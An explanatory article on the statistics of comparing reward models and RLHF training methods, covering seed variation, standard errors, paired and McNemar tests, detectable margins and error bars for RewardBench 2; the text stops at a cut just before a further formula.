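# Comparing reward models and RLHF methods on a small budget: repeated runs, paired tests and detectable margins

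## Reward models, RLHF and the statistics needed to compare them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of techniques for training language models on judgements of which response is better. It suits goals that nobody can write down as a rule, such as helpfulness or good style. Developers can vary the preference data, the training algorithm or the reward model, which gives each response a numerical score. They usually choose between versions by comparing test results.

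Suppose a small team has an established method, A, and a candidate replacement, B. The team trains one model with each and tests both on a benchmark of 1,000 questions. A's model gets 60% right and B's gets 62%. The team can't tell from these two scores whether the gap comes from the method or from chance, because many steps of training involve randomness. A second run of A with the same code and data might have scored 58%, or 62%.

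### From preference pairs to a reward model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the basic pipeline into three steps. Developers first train a pretrained language model on example answers so that it follows instructions (supervised fine-tuning). They then collect preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, they train the language model, from here on called the policy, to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which became the template for this process, used roughly 10,000 examples for the first step, 33,000 prompts for the second and 31,000 for the third.

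A preference pair consists of a prompt x and two responses, one of which (y⁺) a person or an AI annotator preferred to the other (y⁻). The reward model is normally a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of a response into one number, r(x, y). The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects these scores to choices:

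P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)]))

Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of this loss over all pairs:

Loss = log(1 + exp(r(x, y⁻) − r(x, y⁺)))

If the two responses score the same, the predicted probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred response scores one unit higher, the probability rises to 73% and the loss falls to 0.31. If it scores one unit lower, the loss is 1.31.

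The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the result. Two reward models trained on the same pairs can therefore have different zero points. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem, which arises when combining several reward models, by adding a term to the loss that pulls each pair's scores towards zero. Because zero points can differ, a higher average score doesn't show that one reward model is better than another. The comparison has to be based on which responses each model ranks first.

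### Training the policy

In the third step the policy should earn high scores without drifting too far from where it started, because a reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement and becomes unreliable on text unlike its training data. The usual objective is therefore a reward minus a penalty:

maximise: average r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities over responses have moved from those of the starting model. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model.

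Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the classic algorithm for this objective. In each round, the policy generates responses to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. A separate network, the value model, estimates the expected score at each token (a word or piece of a word). PPO then raises the probability of tokens that led to a higher reward than expected and lowers it for those that led to a lower one. To limit each update, PPO computes the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one and stops pushing that ratio away from 1 once it leaves a narrow band. With a band from 0.8 to 1.2, a token whose probability has already risen by 20% gets no further upward push from that batch.

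Two relatives of PPO are relevant to the evidence on run-to-run noise. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the value model and compares several responses to the same prompt. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses similar algorithms but replaces the learned reward with a check of whether an answer is correct, for instance in mathematics. RLVR is distinct from RLHF, so a noise figure from one may not hold for the other.

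Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches for the same objective without a separate reward model. The KL-penalised objective has an exact solution, in which the best policy's probability for a response equals the starting policy's probability times exp(r/β), divided by a constant for the prompt. Turning that equation round expresses the reward through the policy's own probabilities:

r(x, y) = β · log(policy probability / starting-policy probability) + a constant for the prompt

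Both responses in a pair share the prompt, so the constant cancels when this expression goes into the Bradley-Terry formula, leaving a loss that developers can minimise directly on the preference pairs. DPO generates no responses during training, so it is simpler than PPO and takes less compute. According to Lambert, several studies have found DPO "a hair behind" reinforcement learning methods. Random variation between runs can produce or hide a gap that small.

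Best-of-N sampling requires no policy training. The policy generates N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Selection still shifts the distribution of responses, and Eisenstein and colleagues give an upper limit of log N − (N − 1)/N on the resulting KL divergence, or about 1.8 for N = 16. The method is convenient for testing reward models because it doesn't require a PPO run for each one.

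### Three kinds of score

The most direct measure of a reward model is its accuracy on labelled responses. In the simplest form, each test item is a preference pair, the model is right if it scores the better response higher, and guessing yields 50%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) makes the task harder by setting one correct response against three wrong ones, which lowers the chance level to 25%. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains, and the overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores.

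The closest equivalent for policies is the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge, either a person or a language model, prefers one policy's response to another's. Eisenstein and colleagues used PaLM 2-Large to compare responses from the trained and starting policies. They presented each pair in both orders, because judges can favour a response because of its position, sampled eight verdicts per order and took the majority. AI judges have other biases too, notably towards longer answers, and some chat benchmarks now correct for length.

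The third measurement is a downstream benchmark score, such as the percentage of mathematics problems that the finished policy solves. The two-point gap between A and B is a difference between two such scores.

A more accurate reward model does not guarantee a better policy after PPO, even when accuracy correlates strongly with best-of-n results. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models and found a correlation of 0.87 between accuracy on their benchmark and downstream scores under best-of-16 sampling. But when they ran PPO with 17 reward models, those with accuracies from 49.8 to 68.5 led to policies of about the same quality, and performance dropped when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy.

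### What a seed does

Training programs get their random numbers from a pseudorandom number generator, an algorithm that turns a starting number, the seed, into a fixed sequence of numbers that looks random. *Reproducible AI Requires Reproducible Randomness* (Bertrand, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) lists where machine learning uses these numbers: in ordering the training data, setting the initial weights of new layers, and applying dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. PPO also uses them to sample the responses that the policy learns from. An early difference in those responses changes what the policy writes next, and so what it trains on.

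The training seed controls all of these choices within one run, from the starting checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) to the final one. The sampling seed controls the random choices a finished model makes as it answers test questions. Retesting B's one checkpoint with ten sampling seeds gives a steadier score for that checkpoint, but no information about what a second training run would have produced.

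Pretraining and fine-tuning each use a random seed. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained a language model from scratch five times, changing only the seed that controls the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each copy into a reward model five times, with a different seed each time. A team that starts from one public checkpoint can vary only the fine-tuning seed.

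Fixing the training seed lets a team repeat a run, which is very useful for finding bugs, but only if everything else stays the same. Bertrand and colleagues found that PyTorch's implementation of the Philox random number generator does not reproduce the reference algorithm's output, even from an identical internal state. Ordinary software updates can also change results. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning on language models, describes a result that failed to reproduce because a software component had changed, although the discrepancy had looked like seed noise.

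A repeatable result can still be due to an unlikely random draw. *Re-run, Repeat, Reproduce, Reuse, Replicate* (2017) illustrates this with a program that takes random steps of +1 or −1. With the seed 439, the first ten steps are all +1. The chance of that is 1 in 1,024, but anyone who runs the program with that seed will get the same ten steps every time and might conclude that the walk always goes up.

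*Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation* (2021) distinguishes between fixed and random factors in an experiment. The experimenter chooses the values of a fixed factor, and the conclusions hold only for those values. The experimenter samples the values of a random factor to draw conclusions about its whole range. The seed is the typical random factor. A claim that B beats A is meant to hold across seeds, so testing it requires a sample of seeds, and a single seed is a very small sample.

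### The arithmetic of a two-point gap

Suppose the team now trains each method five times, with a new training seed for each run. The first row of the table repeats the original result. The numbers are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. In practice, the spread between runs depends on the method, model and task.

| Run | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 62 |
| 2 | 58 | 63 |
| 3 | 61 | 64 |
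| 4 | 59 | 60 |
| 5 | 62 | 61 |
| Mean | 60 | 62 |

Of the 25 ways to pair a run of A with a run of B, B scores higher in 19, the two tie in three, and A scores higher in three. The gap ranges from six points in B's favour to two points in A's. A team that ran A five times and kept the best model would report 62 for A as well. This is a sensible way to get a good model for release, and Lambert recommends trying several seeds for that purpose, but it is unfair to compare the result with that of a method run only once.

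The **standard deviation** measures the spread among single runs. Method A's five runs differ from their mean by 0, −2, 1, −1 and 2 points. The squares of these differences add up to 10. Dividing by one less than the number of runs gives a variance of 2.5, and its square root, 1.58 points, estimates the run-to-run standard deviation σ. Method B's runs happen to have the same spread. With only one run per method, the formula would divide by zero, so a single run cannot show how much results vary between runs.

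The **standard error** measures the uncertainty of an average. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, so it shrinks as runs are added. Here it is 1.58/√5 = 0.71 points for each method. The squared standard errors of two independent means add, so the standard error of their difference is √(0.71² + 0.71²) = 1.0 point. With one run per method, it would be √(1.58² + 1.58²) = 2.24 points. If A and B were equally good and their scores were normally distributed with this spread, single runs would still differ by two points or more about 37% of the time.

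A standard error describes how much a result would vary if the experimenter drew a different sample, such as other questions or other training seeds. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies these formulas to benchmark questions, treating them as a sample from a much larger pool. A score of 60% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/1,000), or 1.5 points. That figure describes how much one trained model's score would vary across different sets of 1,000 questions. It is close to the 1.58 above by coincidence, and it does not include variation from the training seed.

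A **confidence interval** turns a standard error into a range. The 95% interval comes from a procedure that, over many repeated experiments, would capture the true difference 95% of the time. With plenty of data it extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. With only ten runs σ itself is uncertain, and the appropriate multiplier, from Student's t distribution, is 2.31. The interval for B's advantage is then 2 ± 2.3, from −0.3 to 4.3 points. (The large-sample multiplier would have given 0.04 to 3.96 and a premature announcement.)

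Researchers conventionally call a difference **significant** when its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability, if the methods were equal, of a gap at least as large relative to its standard error as the one observed. With this threshold, 5% of comparisons between equal methods produce a false alarm. The team's p-value is about 0.08, so their result is not significant, consistent with an interval that includes zero. This does not show that the methods are equal, because the same interval includes an advantage of four points.

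**Power** is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when that difference exists. If B's true advantage is two points and σ is 1.58, five runs per method will give a significant result only about 42% of the time.

The **detectable margin** is the smallest true difference that a design would detect with 80% power in a two-sided 5% test. Miller uses the more common name, minimum detectable effect. For five runs per method and this σ, it is about 3.2 points. With a rough estimate of σ, the team could have calculated this before training the ten models and known that the experiment was too small to reliably detect a two-point difference.

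## Deciding what the claim is and which runs must be repeated

What a team needs to repeat depends on what it wants to claim. The team that trained A and B five times each wanted to know whether one method is better than the other, so it made sense to repeat the training runs. Repeating them would have been unnecessary if the team had only wanted to choose between two finished models, and insufficient if it had wanted to recommend B to people who use other base models.

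### Four claims of increasing strength

| Claim | What to repeat | What may stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint claim: this trained model beats that one | Test prompts, and sampled responses if the models answer at random | Both trained models, the judge |
| Reward-model claim: this recipe for reward models beats that one | Reward-model training, with a new seed each time, and test items | Base model, preference data, benchmark |
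| Policy claim: this recipe gives better policies | Policy training, reward-model training if it belongs to the recipe, and test prompts | Base model, preference data, judge |
| General claim: this method works better across base models and datasets | Base models and datasets, with several runs on each, and test prompts | The judge and the scoring rules |

Anything in the last column limits the conclusion. If both arms use the same preference dataset, the result applies only to that dataset, and a broader claim about data collected the same way would require fresh samples of such data.

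Evidence for one row doesn't automatically support the next. In PPO experiments by Malik and colleagues, reward models of very different accuracy led to similar policies, which is a reason not to infer a policy claim from a reward-model claim. For the general claim, the sample size is the number of base models and datasets, so twenty runs on one base model are still a sample of one base model. This matters because *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) found that the ranking of training algorithms can reverse between model sizes.

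### Where randomness enters

Chance affects the final score at six points, listed here in the order of the pipeline:

1. Preference sample: annotators label only some of the pairs they could have labelled.
2. Reward-model seed: this sets the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the preference pairs.
3. Policy seed: this sets the order of the training prompts and the responses that the policy samples while it learns.
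4. Generated responses: a finished policy can answer the same test prompt differently each time, unless it always picks the most probable next token (greedy decoding).
5. Test prompts: another set of questions of the same kind would give a different score.
6. Judge: the same judge may change its verdict on a second reading, and another judge may have other preferences.

DPO involves no reward-model seed unless a reward model labels the preference pairs. A reward-model benchmark uses existing responses, so there is no policy seed to vary.

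The preference sample is easy to overlook because most teams download one dataset and never redraw it. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) measured the effect of the data in a different setting, the training of software agents. It combined three independent batches of training data with eight training seeds. The seed explained at most 10% of the variance in each of three experiments, and repeating the evaluation added none. The rest came from the choice of batch and from a residual that neither explained. The seed's share includes only effects that a given seed has consistently across all the batches, and there is little reason to expect such effects. Most of the variation between runs on a single batch therefore falls into the residual, so a small seed share doesn't mean that retraining on one batch gives stable results.

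Repeating policy training but not reward model training can miss much of the noise. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) studied small simulated control tasks in which a language model writes the reward function. It trained with one reward function and ten reinforcement learning seeds, then with ten reward functions and one seed. On DoorKey-8×8, a grid-world task, the choice of reward function accounted for an estimated 96% of the variance (interval 66% to 100%). The percentage may not carry over to RLHF, where the reward model is trained on preferences, but RLHF experiments have the same design problem.

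Suppose reward-model training adds a standard deviation of 1 point to the policy's score, and policy training adds 1.58 points. If a team trains one reward model and five policies from it, the average score has a standard error of √(1² + 1.58²/5) = 1.22 points. If it trains five reward models and one policy from each, the standard error falls to √((1² + 1.58²)/5) = 0.84 points. The second plan requires four more reward models but the same number of policy runs.

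Judges can disagree enough to change which method looks better. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, scored the same responses with two reward models from different families. The rank correlation between their scores was 0.42 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. A team that uses one judge should claim only that B is better according to that judge.

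Changing the seed doesn't always change the result of a training run. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 20 variants of DPO, using five seeds for each. For 12 of the variants, the final loss was identical to the last byte across all five seeds. Comparing the losses or the saved weights takes minutes and shows whether the seeds produced different results.

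### Why 1,000 prompts are not 1,000 training runs

Answering 1,000 prompts with one trained policy still tests only one training run, so an unlucky seed affects all 1,000 answers.

Suppose that σ is 1.58 points for both methods, and that on 20% of the prompts one model is right and the other wrong. With one run per method and n prompts, the variance of the measured gap, in squared points, is roughly

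2σ² + 2,000/n

With 1,000 prompts, the variance is 5 + 2 = 7, so the standard error is 2.65 points. With 10,000 prompts the standard error is 2.28, and no number of prompts can bring it below 2.24. Five runs per method reduce the first term to 1, so the standard error with 1,000 prompts is at most 1.73. In this example, five runs per method on 1,000 prompts give a smaller standard error than one run per method on any number of prompts.

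Variation between training runs can be larger than the error from the choice of benchmark items. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) used a benchmark of about 1,000 items, for which the choice of items implies an error of ±3.4 points, and found that variation between training runs was roughly twice as large. Those runs used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices instead of the whole network, and differed only in the initial values of those matrices and the order of the data. The figure comes from fine-tuning and needs checking before anyone applies it to RLHF.

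The same mistake can occur with several responses to one prompt. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counts a prompt, its paraphrases and every response to them as a single unit. For one of its measurements, treating each row of data as independent would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold. Even a checkpoint claim therefore needs many different prompts, not just many answers to a few.

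In a small DPO experiment, Afrin and Shihab compared two ways of selecting training prompts, using three training seeds and 120 test prompts. The p-value was 0.41 when they pooled the prompts and 0.25 when they treated the seeds as the units. Neither is significant. Pooling gave the higher p-value here, although one might expect it to make the result look stronger. The pooled analysis applies only to the particular policies they trained, and they treat the seed-level analysis as primary.

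The Multi-Bootstrap, a method for comparing training procedures, accounts for both levels at once. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) introduced it and released many separately trained copies of the language model BERT. The method repeatedly resamples the seeds and the test examples, so its interval reflects uncertainty from the pretraining seed, the fine-tuning seed and the limited test set.

### Two meanings of "multi-seed"

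Results reported over five seeds may come from five trained models or from one model tested five times, and these procedures support different claims.

In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) propose RePO, a method related to DPO. Their main results use greedy decoding and give one score per method. An appendix on "multi-seed evaluation" tests the models again with five sampling seeds. With Qwen3-1.7B as the base model, RePO solves 79.3% of GSM8K problems and DPO 76.1%, each with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. Kim and colleagues accurately present this as evidence of robustness to sampling. It supports a checkpoint claim about those two models on those problems, but a second DPO training run might close or widen the three-point gap. Another chart, for two smaller base models, averages "five random seeds" without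 specifying which kind, so a reader can't tell which claim it supports.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this distinction explicitly in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, which uses RLVR, not RLHF. Their technique, Prefix Sampling, restarts some training attempts from partway through earlier ones so that about half of them succeed. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues, a 14-billion-parameter model trained with Prefix Sampling scores 29.5%, against 24.7% for the baseline at the same training step. The standard deviations over eight evaluations of each checkpoint are 0.9 and 0.8 points, and Zhu and colleagues state that these figures do not estimate variation between training seeds. The two checkpoints clearly differ, but the experiment does not show how often another pair of training runs would produce the same gap.

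In *Joint Reward Modeling*, Yang, Long and colleagues (2026) train a reward model for image editing, called JRM, and use it to improve an image generator by reinforcement learning. They average each benchmark score over five inference seeds. Separately, they repeat the reinforcement learning with three training seeds and find average gains over the original generator of 0.95 ± 0.06 on GEdit-Bench and 0.48 ± 0.04 on ImageEdit-Bench. This is good evidence that training with JRM reliably improves the generator.

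The evidence that JRM beats other reward models is weaker, because Yang and colleagues report no repeated training runs for the others. A reward model trained only to rank images produced gains of 0.82 on GEdit-Bench and 0.23 on ImageEdit-Bench. If that model's runs vary as much as JRM's, its single run is 1.9 standard errors below JRM's average on GEdit-Bench and 5.4 below on ImageEdit-Bench. With σ estimated from three runs, a difference must exceed 4.3 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level, so only the ImageEdit-Bench difference is significant. Even that result applies only to these two particular reward models, because the repeats vary the policy seed but not the reward-model seed.

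Sampling seeds are still worth using, particularly on small tests. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine finished models with 20 sampling seeds and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The variation was largest on two mathematics tests with 30 and 40 questions, where one extra correct answer raises the score by 3.3 or 2.5 points. Sampling noise can also look like training noise. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) resampled responses from one checkpoint and reproduced about 81% of an apparent difference between training seeds.

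*WinDOM* (2026) separates variation in evaluation from variation in training, using reinforcement learning for models that locate items on a computer screen. With greedy decoding, three evaluations of one checkpoint on different processors each gave 278 correct out of 510. Three training runs started from a byte-identical checkpoint and differed only in their seeds. The gap between the best and worst run was 0.4 to 0.9 points, depending on the benchmark. This spread excludes any variation from the earlier fine-tuning that produced the shared checkpoint.

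### Rules to set before training

An appendix by Afrin and Shihab gives design rules for comparing DPO methods, most of which apply equally to PPO. The unit of analysis is the training seed, and prompts count as repeated measurements of each policy. For each seed, every arm starts from the same checkpoint and uses the same data splits for training, calibration and testing. Where possible, the arms also share the random choices made during training, so that runs can be compared in pairs.

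A shared checkpoint needs an exact version identifier. Afrin and Shihab loaded their models by repository name without recording the version, and they acknowledge that they can't recover it. The files under a repository name can change, so a team that adds runs a month later might unknowingly start from different weights.

The arms should also receive the same number of preference pairs, training steps, generated tokens and calls to the judge, unless the comparison is explicitly about cost. All arms should be tuned with the same care. In their mathematics experiments, Kim and colleagues searched for good settings only for the two versions of RePO, which ended up with a learning rate ten times that of the other methods. Extra training seeds would not remove this difference, because it affects every run in the same direction.

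Finally, the team should choose its settings and stopping rule before it sees the final comparison, because the stopping rule can decide which method wins. In the 32-billion-parameter experiment of Zhu and colleagues, Prefix Sampling reached its best score, 42.2%, at step 290, when the baseline stood at 36.8%. The baseline went on to reach 42.6% at step 410. Prefix Sampling therefore leads by 5.4 points if both arms stop at step 290, but trails by 0.4 if each arm keeps its best checkpoint. A team comparing final policies could get either result by choosing the rule afterwards. Zhu and colleagues report both peaks and mainly claim faster training, which these scores support.

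## Comparing two finished models on the same prompts

A team with two trained models can compare them without further training. Malik and colleagues report that running RewardBench 2 takes about 8 minutes for a typical 8-billion-parameter reward model and 30 minutes for a 70-billion-parameter one. The team only has to save the result for every prompt as well, because a test that uses those results can detect much smaller differences than a comparison of two averages.

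### The paired standard error

Some prompts are hard for almost every model. If a team tests two models on the same prompts and many happen to be hard, both scores fall, and much of that effect cancels when the team subtracts one score from the other.

Let A and B stand for the two models' scores on a randomly drawn prompt, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and let A′ and B′ be the same scores minus their averages. The variance of the difference is the average of (A′ − B′)², which expands to the average of A′², plus the average of B′², minus twice the average of A′B′. These terms are the two variances and the covariance:

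Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The covariance is positive when the models tend to succeed on the same prompts. It would be zero if each model had its own random set of prompts. Dividing the variance by the number of prompts, n, and taking the square root gives the standard error of the gap.

Suppose the two models from the opening example, with scores of 60% and 62% on 1,000 questions, have these results:

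| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 510 | 90 | 600 |
| A wrong | 110 | 290 | 400 |
| Total | 620 | 380 | 1,000 |

The variances are 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.240 and 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.236. The covariance is the share of questions both models get right minus the share expected if their successes were unrelated, which is 0.51 − 0.6 × 0.62 = 0.138. The variance of the difference is about 0.200, and the standard error is 1.4 points. Without the covariance term, the standard error would be 2.2 points, and the team would need 2.4 times as many questions to bring it down to 1.4.

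This saving is typical. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard and found that the unpaired formula requires a median of 2.15 times as many test items as the paired one, with a range of 1.33 to 5.39. The ratio is close to 1/(1 − r), where r is the correlation between the two models' scores, so the median corresponds to an r of about 0.53.

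Separate error bars for each model don't show how often the two models disagree, and the threshold for a paired test depends on that. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models follow individual users' preferences, gives each model a 95% interval of roughly ±3 points in each domain and concludes that its rankings are robust. But with intervals of that width, even an unpaired test needs a gap of about 4 points. Two such intervals stop overlapping only at a gap of 6 points, so checking for overlap misses many differences that an unpaired test would find.

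### McNemar's test and its detectable margin

The 800 questions on which the two models agree have no effect on the gap. McNemar's test, published in 1947, uses only the discordant pairs, meaning the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If the models were equally good, each of these questions would be as likely to favour A as B, like the toss of a fair coin. B wins 110 of the 200 tosses, so

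z = (110 − 90) / √(110 + 90) = 1.41

and the p-value is about 0.16. If the models had disagreed on only 40 questions, with B winning 30 of them, the gap would still be two points but z would be 3.16 and the p-value about 0.002. The same gap is stronger evidence when the models rarely disagree.

The variance of the difference equals the share of discordant pairs, d, minus the square of the gap, which is tiny when the gap is small. The standard error is therefore close to √(d/n). A significant result requires a gap of 1.96 standard errors. To detect a true difference 80% of the time, that difference has to be larger by another 0.84 standard errors, so

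detectable margin ≈ 2.8 · √(d/n)

With 1,865 items, the size of RewardBench 2, the detectable margin is about 2.5 points if the models disagree on 15% of items and 1.5 points if they disagree on 5%. With the team's 1,000 questions and 20% disagreement, the margin is 4.0 points, and detecting a two-point difference reliably at that disagreement rate would take about 3,900 questions. A team can estimate the disagreement rate d beforehand from two earlier models of the same kind, since models that share a base model and most of their training data usually disagree less.

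A stricter significance level raises the multiplier. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in twelve languages, uses 1%, which gives a multiplier of 3.42. It has only about 26 test items per language, so two systems that disagree on a quarter of them would need a gap of 34 points to be told apart. For that reason, *PolyRoute* doesn't rank systems within a language.

The normal approximation behind these formulas is also unreliable for small subsets. Computing the p-value exactly from the binomial distribution fixes this, but it doesn't add power. With five discordant pairs, even a 5–0 result has a p-value of 0.06, so no outcome can be significant at the 0.05 level. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing language models for unfair treatment, calculates that detecting a 3-to-1 imbalance takes about 30 discordant pairs. A set of 50 items reaches that number only if the models disagree on 60% of them.

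Testing on a few hundred prompts to save money can give misleading results. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (Lin, 2026) compared ways of choosing video frames for a question-answering model on 900 questions and on a subset of 200. In three of four comparisons, the estimated gain was larger on the subset, up to 3.8 times as large, and in the fourth it changed sign. When Lin drew 20,000 random subsets of 200 from the full results, 35.8% of them reversed the direction of the full-set effect. The detectable margin with 200 questions was 8.3 to 10.4 points, while typical published gains are 1 to 5 points.

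*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a free Python library that can do these calculations. It takes a table of per-item results and returns a gap, an interval and a p-value. The library offers McNemar's test, using the exact form when there are fewer than 25 discordant pairs. It also offers a permutation test, which randomly flips the sign of each item's difference and works for scores that aren't simply right or wrong as well. The library's standard power formula assumes independent samples, so a paired design needs the formula above or the library's simulation option.

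Chandrahas also used the library on published scores for nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test with 14,042 questions. After correction for the 36 possible comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant. Only overall accuracies were public, so the analysis had to be unpaired. A paired test might have distinguished more of the models.

### Prompts that belong together

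The formulas so far treat every prompt as an independent draw, but many test sets contain groups of related prompts, such as several questions about one passage or one problem in several languages. If a reward-model test turns one correct and three wrong responses to one prompt into three preference pairs, all three pairs share the correct response. A model that scores that response too low may get all three wrong.

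Clustered standard errors account for this. For a comparison of two models, the calculation that Miller recommends goes as follows:

1. For each prompt, subtract B's score from A's, then subtract the average difference across all prompts.
2. Add up the results within each group and square each group's total.
3. Add the squares, take the square root and divide by the total number of prompts.

If the prompts in a group are unrelated, their deviations tend to cancel, and the clustered standard error is close to the ordinary paired standard error. If every group has k prompts with identical differences, the clustered error is √k times the ordinary one, as if each group were a single prompt.

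Miller found that accounting for clustering raised the standard error of one model's score on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34. The factor may be smaller for the paired gap between two models, because the effect of a passage that is hard for both mostly cancels out.

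An alternative is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new test set from the existing one, with replacement, and records how much the gap varies. If the prompts are grouped, it has to draw whole groups. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) does this with 30 groups, each made up of six paraphrases of one question.

### Error bars for RewardBench 2

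The six domains of RewardBench 2 count equally toward the overall score, although they differ greatly in size. About 70% of the prompts are real user queries that earlier benchmarks had not used, and the responses come from 20 language models or from people. The table gives the domain scores of a reward model that Malik and colleagues trained from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 Instruct model. Its overall score is 72.8. The last two columns are calculated from the standard error of a single score, √(p(1 − p)/n).

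| Domain | What the best response does | Prompts | Score (%) | Standard error (points) | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Avoids factual errors | 475 | 74.3 | 2.0 | 7% |
| Precise IF | Obeys an exact instruction, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 160 | 44.4 | 3.9 | 29% |
| Math | Reaches the correct answer | 183 | 61.7 | 3.6 | 24% |
| Safety | Refuses or complies as appropriate | 450 | 89.6 | 1.4 | 4% |
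| Focus | Stays on the question | 495 | 90.7 | 1.3 | 3% |
| Ties | Gives any of several valid answers | 102 | 76.4 | 4.2 | 33% |

The table is approximate for Ties because it treats the score as plain accuracy. The score combines accuracy with a check that the reward gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

The standard error of the unweighted average is one-sixth of the square root of the sum of the squared domain standard errors, or about 1.22 points. In an unpaired test, the difference between two independent models with this standard error is significant if it is at least 1.96 × √2 × 1.22, or about 3.4 points. The unpaired detectable margin is 4.8 points.

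Precise IF and Ties together have 262 prompts, or 14% of the benchmark, but contribute 62% of the variance. If every prompt counted equally, the standard error would be 0.9 points instead of 1.2. Weighting domains equally reduces precision as much as discarding nearly half of the prompts. There is good reason to do it, since Focus would otherwise count almost five times as much as Ties. But a team building a similar test would do better to add prompts to the small domains. Doubling Precise IF and Ties would reduce the standard error to 1.0 points, while adding 262 prompts to Focus would leave it practically unchanged.

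The weighting also affects the paired margins. With 1,865 items, the margins of 2.5 points at 15% disagreement and 1.5 at 5% apply to the share of all prompts answered correctly. If the models disagree equally often in every domain, the margins for the official score rise to about 3.0 and 1.7 points.

Malik and colleagues list 21 leading models, and an unpaired test finds no significant difference between any of the 20 pairs of neighbours. The largest gap is 2.0 points, between Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B at 84.1 and LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b at 82.1, and it would have to be about 3.0 points to be significant. If pairing helped as much as it did for the median pair in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, the threshold would drop to about 2.0 points, almost exactly the size of the gap. Half of the neighbouring gaps are 0.4 points or less, and one of those would be significant only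 if the two models disagreed on only about ten of the 1,865 prompts.

The 8-billion-parameter model scores 3.2 points lower than a 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same preference data. An unpaired test of this difference gives a p-value of 0.053, which leaves the benefit of the larger model in doubt. With the median improvement from pairing, the difference would be clearly significant.

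Standard errors do not account for a systematic advantage for one model. Malik and colleagues found that reward models rank responses from their own base model somewhat higher than other reward models do. A test set whose responses all come from one language model could therefore favour reward models built on that model, however many prompts the set contains. RewardBench 2 reduces this problem by mixing responses from many models.

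### When the models answer at random

A conventional reward model gives the same response the same score every time, apart from small numerical differences, so repeating its evaluation is pointless. A policy that samples its answers may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the resulting variance into two parts:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

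Data variance comes from the choice of questions and measures how much the gap between the models' expected scores varies from one question to another. Prediction variance comes from sampling answers to a fixed question. Averaging the scores of K answers from each model to every question divides the prediction variance by K but leaves the data variance unchanged.

In paired comparisons across many benchmarks, Wang found that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise. Models of similar overall ability tend to find the same questions hard, so pairing removes much of the data noise, but their random slips are independent and don't cancel. Pairing and averaging therefore work best together, as Wang illustrates with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The figures are for typical pairs of models near 50% accuracy:

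| Analysis | Standard error of the gap (points) | Gap needed for p < 0.05 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer each | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer each | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2 | 2–4 |

A second example compares two reinforcement learning runs for software engineering that started from the same checkpoint. One run was ahead throughout training on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified, yet an unpaired bootstrap showed no meaningful difference. A paired bootstrap with one answer per issue gave a z-score of 1.7. When Wang averaged each issue's results over five consecutive checkpoints, the z-score rose to 3.5. The data error was only about a sixth of the prediction error, so averaging could remove much of the noise. The conclusion covers only a stretch of training in these two runs, which did not use RLHF.

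Miller gives a detectable margin that includes both kinds of noise:

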